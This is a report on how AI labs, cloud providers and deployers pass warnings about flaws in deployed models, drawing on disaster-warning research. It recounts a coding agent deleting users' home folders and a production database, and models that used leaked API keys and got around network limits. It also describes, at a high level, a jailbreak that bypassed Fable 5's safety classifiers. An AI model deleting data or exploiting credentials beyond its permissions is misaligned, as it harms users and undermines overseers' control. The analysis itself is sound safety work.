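# Warning deployers and users about urgent flaws in AI models

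## Which model flaws need a warning, and who has to act on it

AI developers ("labs") sometimes find out, after a model is in wide use, that it behaves dangerously or that outsiders can make it do so. Often the lab can make a server-side fix, which is a repair on its own computers that requires nothing from anyone else. In other cases, a company that built a product on the model also has to change its settings, or a person who relied on the model has to recheck what it produced. They can do that only if someone tells them. Hardly anyone has studied such warnings directly, so most of the evidence comes from emergency alerts, computer security notices and product recalls.

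In July 2026 OpenAI released a family of models called GPT-5.6. Within days the investor Matt Shumer wrote that the flagship version, Sol, had deleted almost all the files on a Mac, and the software engineer Bruno Lemos wrote that it had deleted an entire production database. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026) includes both complaints. By 16 July Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, had posted an explanation, which Willison (2026) quoted. Codex can run commands on the user's computer. Sottiaux explained that the deletions mostly affected people who had switched on full-access mode without a sandbox (a walled-off area that confines the agent) or the automatic review that rejects high-risk actions. In that state the model would try to redefine $HOME, the variable that holds the location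 of the user's personal folder, to point to a temporary directory, and would then delete the personal folder by mistake.

OpenAI could do some of the repair alone, such as rewording its standing instructions to the model. But Sottiaux also promised "guiding more users towards safer permission modes", which works only if users follow the guidance. Other companies also played a part, because the system prompts that developers write to instruct the model made the behaviour worse when they urged it to be especially persistent, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reported that by 20 August OpenAI had changed Codex to check the target of a deletion before carrying it out. For up to five weeks before that change, much of the protection depended on a setting that users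 controlled.

### Five kinds of flaw

A model flaw is a behaviour or weakness that the model's developer did not intend, including a dangerous capability that the model's safeguards fail to block. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed a similar definition: "any unexpected model behavior that is outside of the defined intent and scope". The word "unexpected" fits the Codex case poorly. Before any user complained, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, had reported that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely, and that Sol scored slightly lower at leaving other people's data alone. Intention is the more useful test, because OpenAI half expected the behaviour but plainly did not intend it.

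A single wrong answer is usually not a flaw in this sense. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. Everyone expects it to miss some messages, so a report of one missed message helps nobody, but a report of an easy, repeatable way around the filter does help. Some failures are at the other extreme, and a developer can't accept them even once.

Flaws differ in the remedy they need, and that decides who has to hear about them.

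A jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, is usually the easiest flaw for a lab to handle alone. OpenAI, for example, can respond without its customers doing anything. It runs classifiers, separate programs that monitor the model while it generates an answer and can cut the answer off. It also says that it reproduces, mitigates and retests jailbreaks as people report them.

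A dangerous capability can also come to light after release, for instance if a model proves better at breaking into computers than tests had suggested. The lab then has to block that use or withdraw the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a long-running model revealed new kinds of failure that pre-release evaluations had missed. These were misbehaviours rather than new capabilities, and OpenAI could simply pause access because the model had not yet been released to customers.

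A lab can correct a model's future answers, but not the harmful or false ones it has already given. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* pointed out that a person usually has to act on a bad chatbot answer before it has consequences, so there is often a little time in which a warning can still help.

When an agent exceeds its permissions, there is no such gap, because it carries out the mistake itself. The limits on its permission may be technical or only implied. Codex users, for example, had granted full access but had not asked for their home folders to be emptied. According to *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training* (Kovacs, 2026), OpenAI published six reports of misaligned behaviour in September 2026, including some about models that used leaked API keys (passwords for software) and got around network limits. The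 direct remedy is to take away the agent's access, and whoever granted the access often has to do it.

The last category is conventional security bugs in the software around the model, which can occur even when the model is not at fault. Researchers at the security firm BeyondTrust found that an attacker could steal a Codex user's credentials for the code-hosting site GitHub by giving a branch of a project a malicious name. TechRadar reported that OpenAI patched that bug. Other bugs require users to install a patch themselves, such as those in LiteLLM, an open-source gateway through which many organisations route their requests to AI models. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* that users were advised to patch immediately when researchers disclosed flaws in LiteLLM in October 2026.

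### Routes from the lab to the end user

The same flaw can need a different response depending on how the model reached the person using it. A deployer is an organisation that builds a lab's model into a product or runs the model for others. An end user is a person who uses the model or a product built on it.

The lab has the most control in its own app. It can change the model, the instructions and the classifiers at once, and it can email account holders or show them a notice on screen. It can also check old conversations for problems. OpenAI, for example, has AI models search past ChatGPT conversations for points where the user's mood worsened, then judge whether misaligned behaviour by ChatGPT caused it, but only where the user's settings allow this use of the data. The lab has less control over the user's own machine, where an outdated app or a risky permission setting can remain after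 the lab fixes the flaw on its servers.

Many deployers connect their software directly to the lab through an API, an interface for sending requests to the model and receiving its answers. The lab knows which organisation holds the account and can write to it, but generally can't write to the people who use that organisation's software. The data the lab can see depends on the contract. Some organisations have zero data retention, which means the lab does not store their prompts and answers. Anthropic changed its terms for these organisations from 9 June 2026, but only for certain models.

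API customers may also stay on a pinned version, a fixed version of a model that a deployer keeps using after newer ones appear. Deployers pin versions because an unannounced change can break a product. But if the lab fixes a flaw by training a better successor, the pinned version still has the flaw, although a filter that the lab places in front of every version does cover it. On 31 July 2026, OpenAI announced in *Белешке о издању* (2026), the Serbian-language page of its release notes, that GPT-5.4 would leave Codex a month later for people who sign in with ChatGPT but would stay available through the API. OpenAI told customers to update workspace defaults, saved model settings, managed configurations, custom agents and scheduled tasks. Any of these can still use an old version, and the deployer has to check them.

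A cloud provider adds another company between the lab and the deployer. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells Anthropic's Claude models through its Bedrock service, and how much of the traffic Anthropic can see has varied by model. For Claude Fable 5, AWS required customers to opt into data sharing before using the model. For Fable 5.1, AWS keeps prompts and outputs for safety review within its own systems, and customers don't have to share them with Anthropic, according to HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*.

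The lab can still get a model switched off through a cloud provider. InfoQ (2026) reported that on 12 June 2026, AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to cut off every customer from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their launch. The stated reason was a US export-control directive, but a lab could make the same request over a flaw. Even after this complete withdrawal, teams that had turned on data sharing for those three days had to restore the old setting themselves. Telling them is largely up to AWS, which holds their accounts. That makes AWS a relay, an organisation that must pass on a warning before it can reach the people at risk.

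End users of a deployer's product are further away still. They may not know which lab's model they are using, and Cattell and colleagues note that the version is not apparent to them either. A data breach in November 2026 suggests how long a warning about a model flaw might take to reach them, since such a warning would pass through the same chain of companies. Notion, which makes workplace software, used the hosting company Fireworks AI to run open-weight models inside its product. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks told Notion on the evening of 2 November that intruders had reached a small set of data, which looked like synthetic test data. Notion had disconnected its systems by the next morning. Fireworks said on 6 November that customer data might be involved and confirmed the final dataset on 8 November. Notion contacted the affected customers on 9 November,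 a week after the first notice, though both companies seem to have been trying. For the vast majority of affected workspaces, the stolen chats were not labelled to show who had written them.

The lab that trained the model doesn't appear in Notion's timeline, which is normal for downloaded weights. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's files, so the lab can't change or withdraw existing copies or see how people use them, and it has no list of users. Even an organisation's own administrators can lose track of copies. AWS describes controls that let a company restrict the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 across its accounts, but notes that they don't cover copies that staff import themselves or run directly on rented servers.

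In *Building Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues (2024) write that problems in public models are difficult to track and fix, and that there appear to be no processes for the models' lifecycle and ownership. They also describe the weights as a file of billions of numbers, more data than code. A fix therefore often means a whole new file rather than a small patch. Fine-tuned copies, which someone has trained further and often released under another name, are harder to fix because the flaw may or may not have survived the extra training, and somebody has to test each copy to find out.

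Set against each other, flaws and routes divide the work roughly like this:

| Flaw | Lab's own app | Direct API | Cloud resale | Deployer's product | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Server-side fix is enough | Enough if a filter stops it; otherwise deployer leaves the pinned version | As for the API, once the cloud provider applies the fix | As for the API or cloud route underneath | Whoever runs the copy adds a filter or replaces the model |
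| Dangerous capability | Server-side fix is enough | Enough to stop misuse; deployer needs a replacement if the lab withdraws the model | Cloud provider blocks or withdraws; deployer may need a replacement | Deployer may need a replacement | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Harmful or false answers | Enough for new answers; user rechecks old ones | Deployer leaves the pinned version and rechecks stored output | As for the API | Deployer also tells end users, who recheck what they acted on | Whoever runs the copy replaces it; users recheck |
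| Agent exceeding its permissions | Lab adds checks; user narrows access and restores data | Deployer narrows access and edits its prompts | As for the API | Deployer narrows access; end user disconnects accounts | Whoever runs the copy narrows access |
| Conventional security bug | Enough on the lab's servers; user updates installed software and replaces exposed keys | Deployer updates its own software and replaces exposed keys | Cloud provider patches its servers; deployer as for the API | Deployer patches; end user replaces exposed passwords | Whoever runs the copy patches the software around it |

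The right-hand column looks even worse when the person running the copy wants to misuse it. A hospital that downloaded a model has good reason to act on a warning about false answers, but someone who downloaded a model to misuse it has no reason to act on a warning about a jailbreak and may find the information useful.

### What a fix leaves behind

Even when a server-side fix prevents future harm, it doesn't undo harm already done. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user of an earlier model, GPT-5.4, reports asking Codex to delete unnecessary files from a project folder and losing about 700 GB from the whole drive. The user suggested new safeguards to OpenAI, but by then was trying to salvage files with recovery software.

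Exposed credentials are especially bad because a thief can keep using them. In May 2026 the company behind LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing a master key. It removed the file but did not revoke the key, and in October an attacker used the key to release a version of LiteLLM that stole its users' credentials. People downloaded that version about 49,000 times in the roughly two hours it was available, and within four and a half hours of the upload the attacker was testing stolen AWS logins to see which AI models they gave access to, according to Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. Taking the package down did not protect anyone who had already installed it. Those users had to replace their keys, and a notice the next morning would have come too late for some of them.

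Flaws in code and advice are less dramatic and may be harder to trace. Suppose a model has been writing login pages with a security hole. Retraining it improves future login pages but doesn't fix the ones already in products, whose owners may not remember which model wrote what. Someone who changed a medicine dose on a chatbot's advice is in a similar position. Cattell and colleagues point out that once the lab has fixed a hosted model, nobody outside can reproduce the problem. A user who suspects an old answer can't check it by asking the old model again. If the lab fixed the flaw silently, the user may never have reason to suspect anything. The flaw remains in copies already downloaded, where anyone can reproduce it.

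A warning can reduce this leftover harm only if it reaches someone who then acts on it. Receipt means that the warning reaches a person able to act on it and that the person notices it. Interpretation means working out what the warning means, whether it applies to the recipient and whether to believe it. Even a short technical message can be misinterpreted. Sottiaux wrote that the deletions "most commonly" occurred in full-access mode, but Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* changed this to "almost always", which might reassure a reader who uses another mode. Protective action is what the recipient then does to reduce the harm, such as switching models, revoking an agent's access or rechecking past output.

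## How people get from an alert to protective action

Since the 1950s, sociologists have studied floods, hurricanes, tornadoes and chemical accidents to find out why some people act on a warning and others who receive the same one do not. *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (Mileti and Sorensen, 1990) reviewed more than 200 studies for FEMA, the US emergency agency, and described a sequence that later researchers have kept using.

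A person first has to hear the warning, and may not if a siren is out of range or the television is on but nobody is listening closely. The person then understands the warning, by which Mileti and Sorensen mean attaching a meaning to it, whether or not the sender intended that one. For example, one person who hears a flood warning may imagine a wall of water, while another imagines ankle-deep runoff. Next, the person decides whether to believe the warning, and then personalises it by concluding that the danger applies to them or their family. Finally, they decide what to do and try to do it. Even people who have firmly decided to leave can fail to do so, for instance because a pet is missing.

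People check what they have heard throughout this process. According to Mileti and Sorensen, telephone lines jam after a public warning mainly because people call friends and relatives to ask what they make of it and what they are going to do. People go through the sequence again with each new piece of information, so their eventual response is the result of several decisions. The order of the stages varies from person to person, and some people respond without going through every stage.

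A Codex user who read OpenAI's explanation of the file deletions in July 2026 faced much the same stages. They needed some idea of what a sandbox is to understand the explanation, and they needed to know whether full-access mode was on to personalise it. Someone who had switched that mode on months earlier and forgotten about it could believe the explanation and still think it didn't apply to them. Users still have to check the setting themselves, though this is easier than predicting whether a river will reach their street.

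### The Protective Action Decision Model

*The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) describes the same process in more detail. The model starts with three kinds of information a person can receive. Environmental cues are the sights, sounds and smells of the danger, such as a funnel cloud. Social cues are what other people are seen doing, such as neighbours packing their cars. Warnings are messages that travel from a source through a channel to a receiver. The receiver's language, money, abilities and contacts affect what happens next.

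Before people can decide how to respond to a warning, they have to encounter it, pay attention to it and understand it. In Saragosa, Texas, tornado warnings on an English-language radio station did not reach the residents who listened to Spanish-language stations. Technical terms keep other people from understanding a warning. Lindell and Perry include "millirem" and "hypocenter" among their examples, and "pinned version" would probably confuse many people who use AI products.

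Information that gets this far shapes beliefs about the threat, the possible protective actions and the other parties involved:

- Beliefs about the threat concern how likely it is, what it would do to the person and how often it comes to mind.
- Beliefs about a protective action concern whether it works and what it takes in money, time, skill and other people's cooperation.
- Beliefs about the other parties, whom the model calls stakeholders, concern how much they know, whether they are honest and whose job it is to provide protection.

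Perceived risk usually matters, but Lindell and Perry report that other beliefs sometimes matter more. People are more likely to adopt a precaution if they think it works. Cost has had only small and statistically insignificant effects, but the precautions studied were mostly cheap, so this finding is a poor guide to how a deployer would respond if it had to rebuild and retest a product around a different model.

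These beliefs affect how people answer five questions. The table shows each question as it applies to a household facing a hurricane and to a hypothetical deployer that has just heard its coding agent may delete files.

| Question | Household | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a real threat? | Is the storm really coming here? | Has this happened to anyone, or is it a rumour? |
| Do I need protection? | Will the water reach my street? | Do we use that version, and can it delete anything? |
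| What could I do? | Leave, or move upstairs | Narrow the agent's access, change models or switch the feature off |
| Which option is best? | Where to go, and by which road | Which change breaks the least for customers |
| Does it have to be now? | Tonight or tomorrow morning | Tonight or in the next release |

People who can't clearly answer one of these questions start looking for information. They work out what they need to know, where they might find it and whether they need it straight away. Lindell and Perry argue that ambiguous warnings make people spend time searching when they could be protecting themselves, and that this can go on until it is too late. For example, notices to boil drinking water often don't specify whether this includes water for ice, brushing teeth or washing vegetables. A notice telling a deployer to "review agent permissions" would be just as ambiguous.

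Circumstances can still prevent people from acting on their decision. Some households have no car, and others won't leave until the whole family is together. At a deployer, the only engineer with the right password might be on holiday.

Lindell and Perry don't expect many people to go through every step in order. An extremely credible or powerful source can get people to act immediately without explaining why. A lab has some of that power over its direct customers, but none over someone who has downloaded the weights.

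### Milling

Researchers use the term "milling" for the checking people do between receiving a warning and responding to it. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018), a US review of research on alerts, reports that milling happens regardless of the hazard, the source of the warning or the technology that delivers it. Waiting for family members and gathering supplies delay the response further.

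Some of the most detailed field evidence is more than 40 years old. For *Community Response to Natural Hazard Warnings*, Leik, Carter and colleagues (1981) carried out more than 9,000 interviews in 31 US communities, both before and after a threat where possible. Where the authorities issued a tornado warning, about two thirds of the people interviewed said they had looked for more information. In floods and hurricanes, standard mass media warnings also led people to look for more information, but did not directly lead them to consider leaving home.

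One of the disasters they studied was a flash flood that hit Rochester, Minnesota, very late in the evening, during major power cuts. Only 38% of the residents interviewed knew of a flood warning before the flooding became significant. Most first learned that something might be wrong when relatives, friends or neighbours checked on them. In both this flood and another in Clarksburg, West Virginia, most residents of the flood plain never left, and water near the home was the best predictor of whether a household considered leaving. Many people seem to have waited for the flood itself to confirm the danger, which used up the time that a warning is supposed to provide.

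The false missile alert in Hawaii on 13 January 2018 left far less time for checking. Murthy, Krishna and colleagues (2019) report in *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions* that the alert went out at 8:07 a.m., told people to seek shelter and stood for 38 minutes before the state's emergency agency retracted it. Most residents who answered a survey had looked for more information instead of taking shelter immediately, according to *Don't panic*, a University of Georgia article. Checking could reveal that the alert was false, but if a missile had been coming, it would have used up minutes that people needed to find shelter. Lindell and Perry make a similar point about milling in general: people who confirm a warning can become more willing to follow its advice, but they follow it later.

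A fuller message might leave people with less to check. In *Milling and Public Warnings*, Wood, Mileti and colleagues (2018) compared mobile-phone warnings that contained different amounts of information. They measured how well respondents understood, believed and personalised each message, how it affected their decisions, and how much milling (searching for and confirming information) they intended to do. Longer messages reduced intended milling, and the researchers conclude that this shortens the delay before people act. But they inferred the shorter delay from intentions, and someone who expects to act straight away may still ring a relative first when a real alert arrives.

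*A Walk in the Park?* reports evidence against milling, in which people seek more information before acting on a warning. It tested weather warnings from an app in a virtual city, and receiving a warning did not make participants more likely to want further information, though those who felt more anxious did want more. However, people in a simulation have little to lose if they don't check. *Testing the public’s response to receiving severe flood warnings* simulated emergency phone alerts in focus groups. Of the actions participants said they would take, 92% were preparing to leave, assessing whether the message was true and how serious the risk was, contacting people, or clicking the link. Of those who had been through a flood before, 87% said they would prepare to leave, compared with 35% of all participants, though the groups were small.

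*Evolutionary Characteristics and Influencing Factors of Public Response Behaviors* analysed online comments about Typhoon Ragasa, which struck southern China in September 2025. It found that most comments during the warning phase sought information, such as when the typhoon would arrive, how strong the wind would be and whether work would be suspended. Some people offered advice. The comments don't show how long anyone delayed, and people who packed and left may never have posted. Still, the questions about work suggest that some people couldn't settle their plans until their employer had decided. End users who depend on a deployer could similarly have to wait for its decision.

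### Multiplying the stages

Suppose that a deployer has to receive a warning, understand it, believe it and act on it. Its chance of being protected is then a product of four probabilities:

P(protected) = P(receives) × P(understands, if it receives) × P(believes, if it understands) × P(acts, if it believes)

Each probability after the first is conditional on the deployer having got through the earlier stages. "Understands" includes working out whether the warning applies, which Mileti and Sorensen treat separately as personalising.

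In this invented example, a lab warns 1,000 deployers. Each has a 0.8 probability of receiving the warning, 0.7 of understanding it, 0.8 of believing it and 0.5 of acting on it. The other columns show what happens if the lab raises the probability of receiving the warning to 0.95 or of acting on it to 0.9.

| Deployers remaining | Starting case | Receipt raised to 0.95 | Action raised to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
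| Warned | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Receive | 800 | 950 | 800 |
| Understand | 560 | 665 | 560 |
| Believe | 448 | 532 | 448 |
| Act | 224 | 266 | 403 |

No single stage loses more than half of the deployers that reach it, yet fewer than a quarter end up protected. Improving one stage multiplies the number protected by that stage's new probability divided by its old one. Raising the probability of receipt from 0.8 to 0.95 multiplies the number by about 1.19, which protects another 42 deployers. Raising the probability of action from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies it by 1.8, which protects another 179. Even if every deployer received the alert, only 280 in total would be protected. The weakest stage has the most room for improvement, but it may also be the hardest to improve, because sending another email is much easier than getting a company to retest its product.

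Warnings fail at different stages in different disasters. In the hurricanes that Leik and colleagues studied, 88% of households received the official warning, but more than 60% of the people interviewed in Miami and Mobile did not evacuate. In the flash floods, only 63% of households received the warning. Organisations often fared worse in sudden disasters. Even where the weather service had issued a warning, about 53% of the organisations interviewed after tornadoes and 57% of those interviewed after flash floods had not received it. In the hurricanes, which gave days of notice, all the organisations interviewed knew about the warning. If model flaws follow the same pattern, a lab with only hours to warn people should focus first on reaching them, while a lab with weeks should focus more on getting them to act.

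Leik and colleagues also used their household interviews to build a staged model of what led people to check a flood or hurricane warning, see themselves at risk, consider leaving and then leave. More than 40% of households that considered leaving left without any further prompting. In Mobile, people with a good idea of where to go were 19.6 percentage points more likely to evacuate. This doesn't prove that having a destination in mind caused them to evacuate, because people who already meant to leave had more reason to think about where to go.

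Multiplying the probabilities gives an exact result only if everyone who acts has passed through every stage and each probability was measured among people who reached that stage. If some deployers act because they trust the lab, without understanding the flaw, the result is too low. Probabilities taken from separate surveys may not have been measured among people who reached the relevant stage.

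The formula also doesn't account for time. A deployer that dismisses a warning on Monday may check with the lab and believe it by Wednesday, so each probability needs to be tied to a deadline. If half of the 224 deployers in the example took more than a day to act, and attackers were exploiting the flaw within hours, at most 112 would be protected in time.

Changing one probability can also change the others. The 150 extra deployers the lab reaches by raising the probability of receipt to 0.95 may have neglected inboxes and nobody in charge of the product. If they understood and believed the warning as often as the rest but acted with a probability of 0.3 rather than 0.5, the improvement would protect 25 more deployers instead of 42.

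Repeated warnings can also lead people to delay protecting themselves. Leik and colleagues ran a laboratory game in which volunteers managed a small business on a computer while simulated tornadoes approached. After each warning, players could carry on, take some precautions that reduced production, or shut down. As players gained experience, those who received more frequent or more detailed messages waited longer before taking protective action, apparently because they expected more news to arrive in time. Wood and colleagues' finding that longer messages reduce checking may therefore apply better to someone facing an unfamiliar threat than to a deployer that gets security notices every week. The experienced deployer may use the extra detail to work out how long it can put off a change.

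### Adding a relay

When end users have to act and only the deployer can reach them, the deployer is a relay, and a second chain follows the first:

P(user protected) = P(deployer receives, understands, believes and passes it on) × P(user receives, understands, believes and acts, if the deployer passes it on)

In the invented example, each of the 1,000 deployers now has 100 users, and both chains have the same four probabilities as before. Each chain succeeds with a probability of 0.224, so both succeed with a probability of about 0.05 (0.224 × 0.224). Roughly 5,000 of the 100,000 users are therefore protected.

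That average doesn't show a further risk. If a deployer fails to pass on the warning, all of its users miss it. If one company served half of the 100,000 users, 50,000 people could have no chance of being warned unless a single employee opened an email.

Adding a second route can more than double the number of users protected. Suppose the lab also publishes a notice that independently reaches 30% of users. The chance that a user hears from the deployer is 0.224 × 0.8, or about 0.18, so the chance of hearing from the deployer, the lab or both is 1 − (0.82 × 0.7), or about 0.43. If these users understand, believe and act at the same rates as before, about 11,900 are protected. The gain would be smaller if the notice mostly reached users whose deployers had already told them.

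Disaster warnings often pass through intermediaries, who may have to interpret them as well as forward them. *The Effectiveness of Disaster Risk Communication*, a systematic review, describes a cyclone warning in India in December 2003 that began as a technical report. It passed through several layers of government, and districts translated it into local languages before people spread it by word of mouth. The technical report included no advice on whether to evacuate, so district administrators had to decide. A deployer is in a similar position if a lab describes a flaw without explaining what it means for the deployer's customers.

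Organisations that relay warnings also fail to use connections they have. At the tornado sites where Leik and colleagues could compare plans with events, organisations used only 47% of the warning links they had expected to use. At the flash-flood sites, they used 37%. Mileti and Sorensen describe another common gap, which occurs when organisations have different ideas about who is responsible for what: "I thought they were going to do it". A lab, a cloud provider and a deployer in the same chain could easily each assume that another has told the users.

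A relay that understands its job may still have reasons not to pass on a warning. In a two-level version of the business game, one player watched the tornado and decided when to warn two others, who ran the businesses. Some warners started with a fixed $15, while others earned money according to how much the businesses produced. Both kinds lost $3 whenever a tornado hit a business they had not adequately warned. Leik and colleagues scored the warnings from 0 to 15 for frequency, detail and recommended action. During the first tornado, warners on fixed pay averaged 8.6 and those paid by output averaged 1.9. The gap narrowed later but remained large. By the fourth and fifth tornadoes, warners paid by output issued almost no warnings until about eight minutes before the tornado hit or missed, although they had been receiving updates for 16 minutes.

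The players were mostly students and the sums were small, but Mileti and Sorensen report a real-world parallel at Mount St. Helens, where officials moved evacuation boundaries partly to keep businesses accessible. A deployer risks losing customers if it tells them its product gave them bad answers, so its incentives resemble those of the warners paid by output.

### Where the comparison with disasters breaks down

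In *The social psychology of public response to warnings*, Mileti and Peek (2000) argue that people respond to warnings on the same principles across floods, earthquakes, tornadoes, explosions and toxic chemicals. If so, people warned about software probably also mill, meaning they check with others before acting. The sequence from alert to action probably carries over to model flaws, but the percentages may not, and several features of model flaws have no good equivalent in a flood.

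Many model flaws give no visible sign. A false answer can look just like a true one, so users may have no warning cue comparable to seeing water near the house in a flood. Lindell and Perry point out that radiation and some toxic chemicals give no environmental cues either, which makes a nuclear accident a closer comparison than a flood. During the accident at Three Mile Island, according to Mileti and Peek, more than ten times as many people evacuated as the authorities had advised to leave, and 83% of evacuees gave confusing and conflicting information as a reason. When people can't see a hazard, they depend more on what others tell them, and a confusing message can lead them to do too much as well as too little.

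Some model flaws leave visible damage, such as a deleted folder. This is an unmistakable cue, but it comes too late to help the folder's owner. If the owner complains publicly, the complaint becomes a social cue for everyone else. In the Codex case, public complaints came before OpenAI's explanation and may have made it easier to believe.

The recipients are different too, because a deployer is an organisation and most research on warnings is about households. Mileti and Sorensen counted about 200 publications on how the public responds, but only a few analytical case studies of the organisations that detect hazards and issue warnings. How an ordinary company responds to a warning is a different question from either. Leik and colleagues interviewed people at factories, hotels, offices and shopping centres, but mainly about their contacts with other organisations. The interviews therefore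 show whether a hotel heard the warning, but not how it decided whether to move its guests.

Their laboratory work suggests that people respond more slowly when they have to agree on what to do. Two players deciding together took an average of 50 seconds after each message in the first tornado, compared with 20 seconds for someone playing alone. By the third tornado, the averages had fallen to 25 and nine seconds. A company may need agreement from engineers, lawyers and whoever answers to customers, who won't be waiting on an intercom as the players were. But Mileti and Sorensen found that organisations do better in an emergency when the work resembles their normal routine. This should favour a deployer that changes models every month over one that has kept the same pinned version since it launched its product.

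Attackers can also read a warning. A detailed description of a jailbreak or an unpatched security bug may help people exploit it while deployers are still checking whether it is real. Forecasters can be as specific as they like about a hurricane because the warning doesn't change the storm's path. Mileti and Sorensen's review includes nuclear and terrorist attacks, but sounding a siren doesn't help an enemy launch a missile. The problem is much less serious for false answers or an agent that deletes files by mistake, because usually no attacker would benefit from the details.

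The source of the warning also differs. Mileti and Peek write that staff at nuclear power plants detect and assess the danger, but state, city or county officials usually decide whether to warn the public. A lab often does all of this itself, about a product it built and sells. Lindell and Perry say people judge a source by its expertise, trustworthiness and responsibility for protecting them. Recipients will probably credit a lab with expertise, but they may suspect it of playing down the problem, which it has a commercial reason to do. Mileti and Peek suggest naming a mixture of scientists, officials and reputable organisations as the source, because no single one is credible to everyone.

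People who receive an alert may also leave the problem to the lab because the lab is responsible for the hazard. Lindell and Perry describe early research that blamed poor earthquake preparation on residents' belief that the federal government was chiefly responsible for coping with earthquakes. Deployers have seen labs fix many flaws on the labs' own servers, so they could easily assume that the lab will also handle a flaw that requires deployers to act.

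Finally, many model flaws come with no deadline for acting. A hurricane warning gives people a rough deadline, and they tend to move faster as it approaches. Earthquake programmes can't give one, and Lindell and Perry observe that people then tend to monitor the situation passively until disaster strikes. A deployer that has to recheck six months of model-written code is much like a Californian wondering when to bolt the house to its foundation. A lab can create a deadline for leaving an old model by announcing when it will withdraw it, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4 in Codex, but it has no such control over code that is already in someone else's product.

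## Deciding when a flaw warrants a warning

A warning costs something even when it is correct. Deployers stop other work to find out whether the flaw affects them, and some switch off features that their customers pay for. If the flaw turns out not to exist, they have done all this for nothing. A lab can weigh these costs against the likely benefit by warning people when

p × H × e > C

Here p is the chance that the flaw is real and usable, H is the harm the flaw would do without a warning, e is the share of that harm a warning would prevent, and C is the downside of issuing the warning.

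In an invented case where p is 0.1, H is $50 million and C is $1 million, the expected harm is $5 million. A warning that would avert 30% of that harm (e = 0.3) saves $1.5 million on average and is worth sending. A warning that would avert only 10% (e = 0.1) saves $500,000, half of what it costs. The break-even point is e = 0.2. The danger and the strength of the evidence are the same in both cases, but recipients can do more about the flaw in the first.

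So e depends partly on how well the lab communicates. In the invented example, 224 of the 1,000 warned deployers were protected. If every deployer faced the same harm, e would be 0.224 and the warning would save $1.12 million, which makes it just about worth sending. If only 112 acted in time, it would save $560,000, and the lab should either not send it or find a better way to reach people.

H includes only the harm that remains after the lab has done what it can on its own servers. C includes the recipients' time, the disruption to their products, their reduced attention to the next warning and, for some flaws, the help that a notice gives attackers. The law may require a notice regardless of the result of this calculation.

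Nobody will know these numbers precisely, and estimates of H could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but a rough answer is often enough. With e at 0.3, the warning in the example is worth sending as long as p is above about 0.067, so a team that can't agree whether p is 0.1 or 0.4 can send it without settling the argument.

A lab can also wait and run more tests. Suppose one day of testing would show for certain whether the flaw is real. Warning immediately has an expected net benefit of $500,000 when e is 0.3. If the lab waits, it pays the $1 million only if the flaw is real, which has a one in ten chance. Even if the delay cuts e to 0.25, the expected net benefit is 0.1 × ($12.5 million − $1 million), or $1.15 million. Waiting is better as long as e stays above 0.12. E could fall below that within hours if attackers are already using stolen keys, but this is less likely with a flaw that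 nobody outside a research team has exploited.

### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed about almost every term in this calculation, and the government had the power to act on its own judgment. One result was the AWS notice that cut customers off from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

Anthropic had released both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work, while Fable 5 was for everyone and had classifiers meant to block dangerous hacking requests. Those classifiers were therefore the main barrier between the public and a model that, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), can find and exploit software vulnerabilities more effectively than any other.

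Amazon's researchers found a way to bypass them. On Thursday evening, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials to share its report, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. ITWeb's *Fix this code* (2026) instead places the 90-minute deadline after the government's letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m.

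The letter put both models under export controls. Anthropic could no longer give access to any foreign national, including those in the United States and on its own staff. Americans could still legally use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, told customers that the order had forced the shutdown. It said that the letter gave no specifics and that Anthropic believed a jailbreak had prompted the order. Most of the rest argued that the jailbreak was minor. The most useful line for a deployer was probably the confirmation that every other Anthropic model still worked, since it identified a fallback. Fortune (2026) noted that these included Claude Opus 4.8,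 the company's latest less powerful model. Anthropic apologised and promised more details within 24 hours, but couldn't give a date for the models' return.

A deployer that had built on Fable 5 in its first three days therefore had one evening to switch to a weaker model, without knowing for how long. Some users of Mythos 5 lost more. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that many allied governments were already relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. The order was meant to keep adversaries from using Mythos for attacks, but it also stopped these governments from using it for defense.

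#### The dispute over severity

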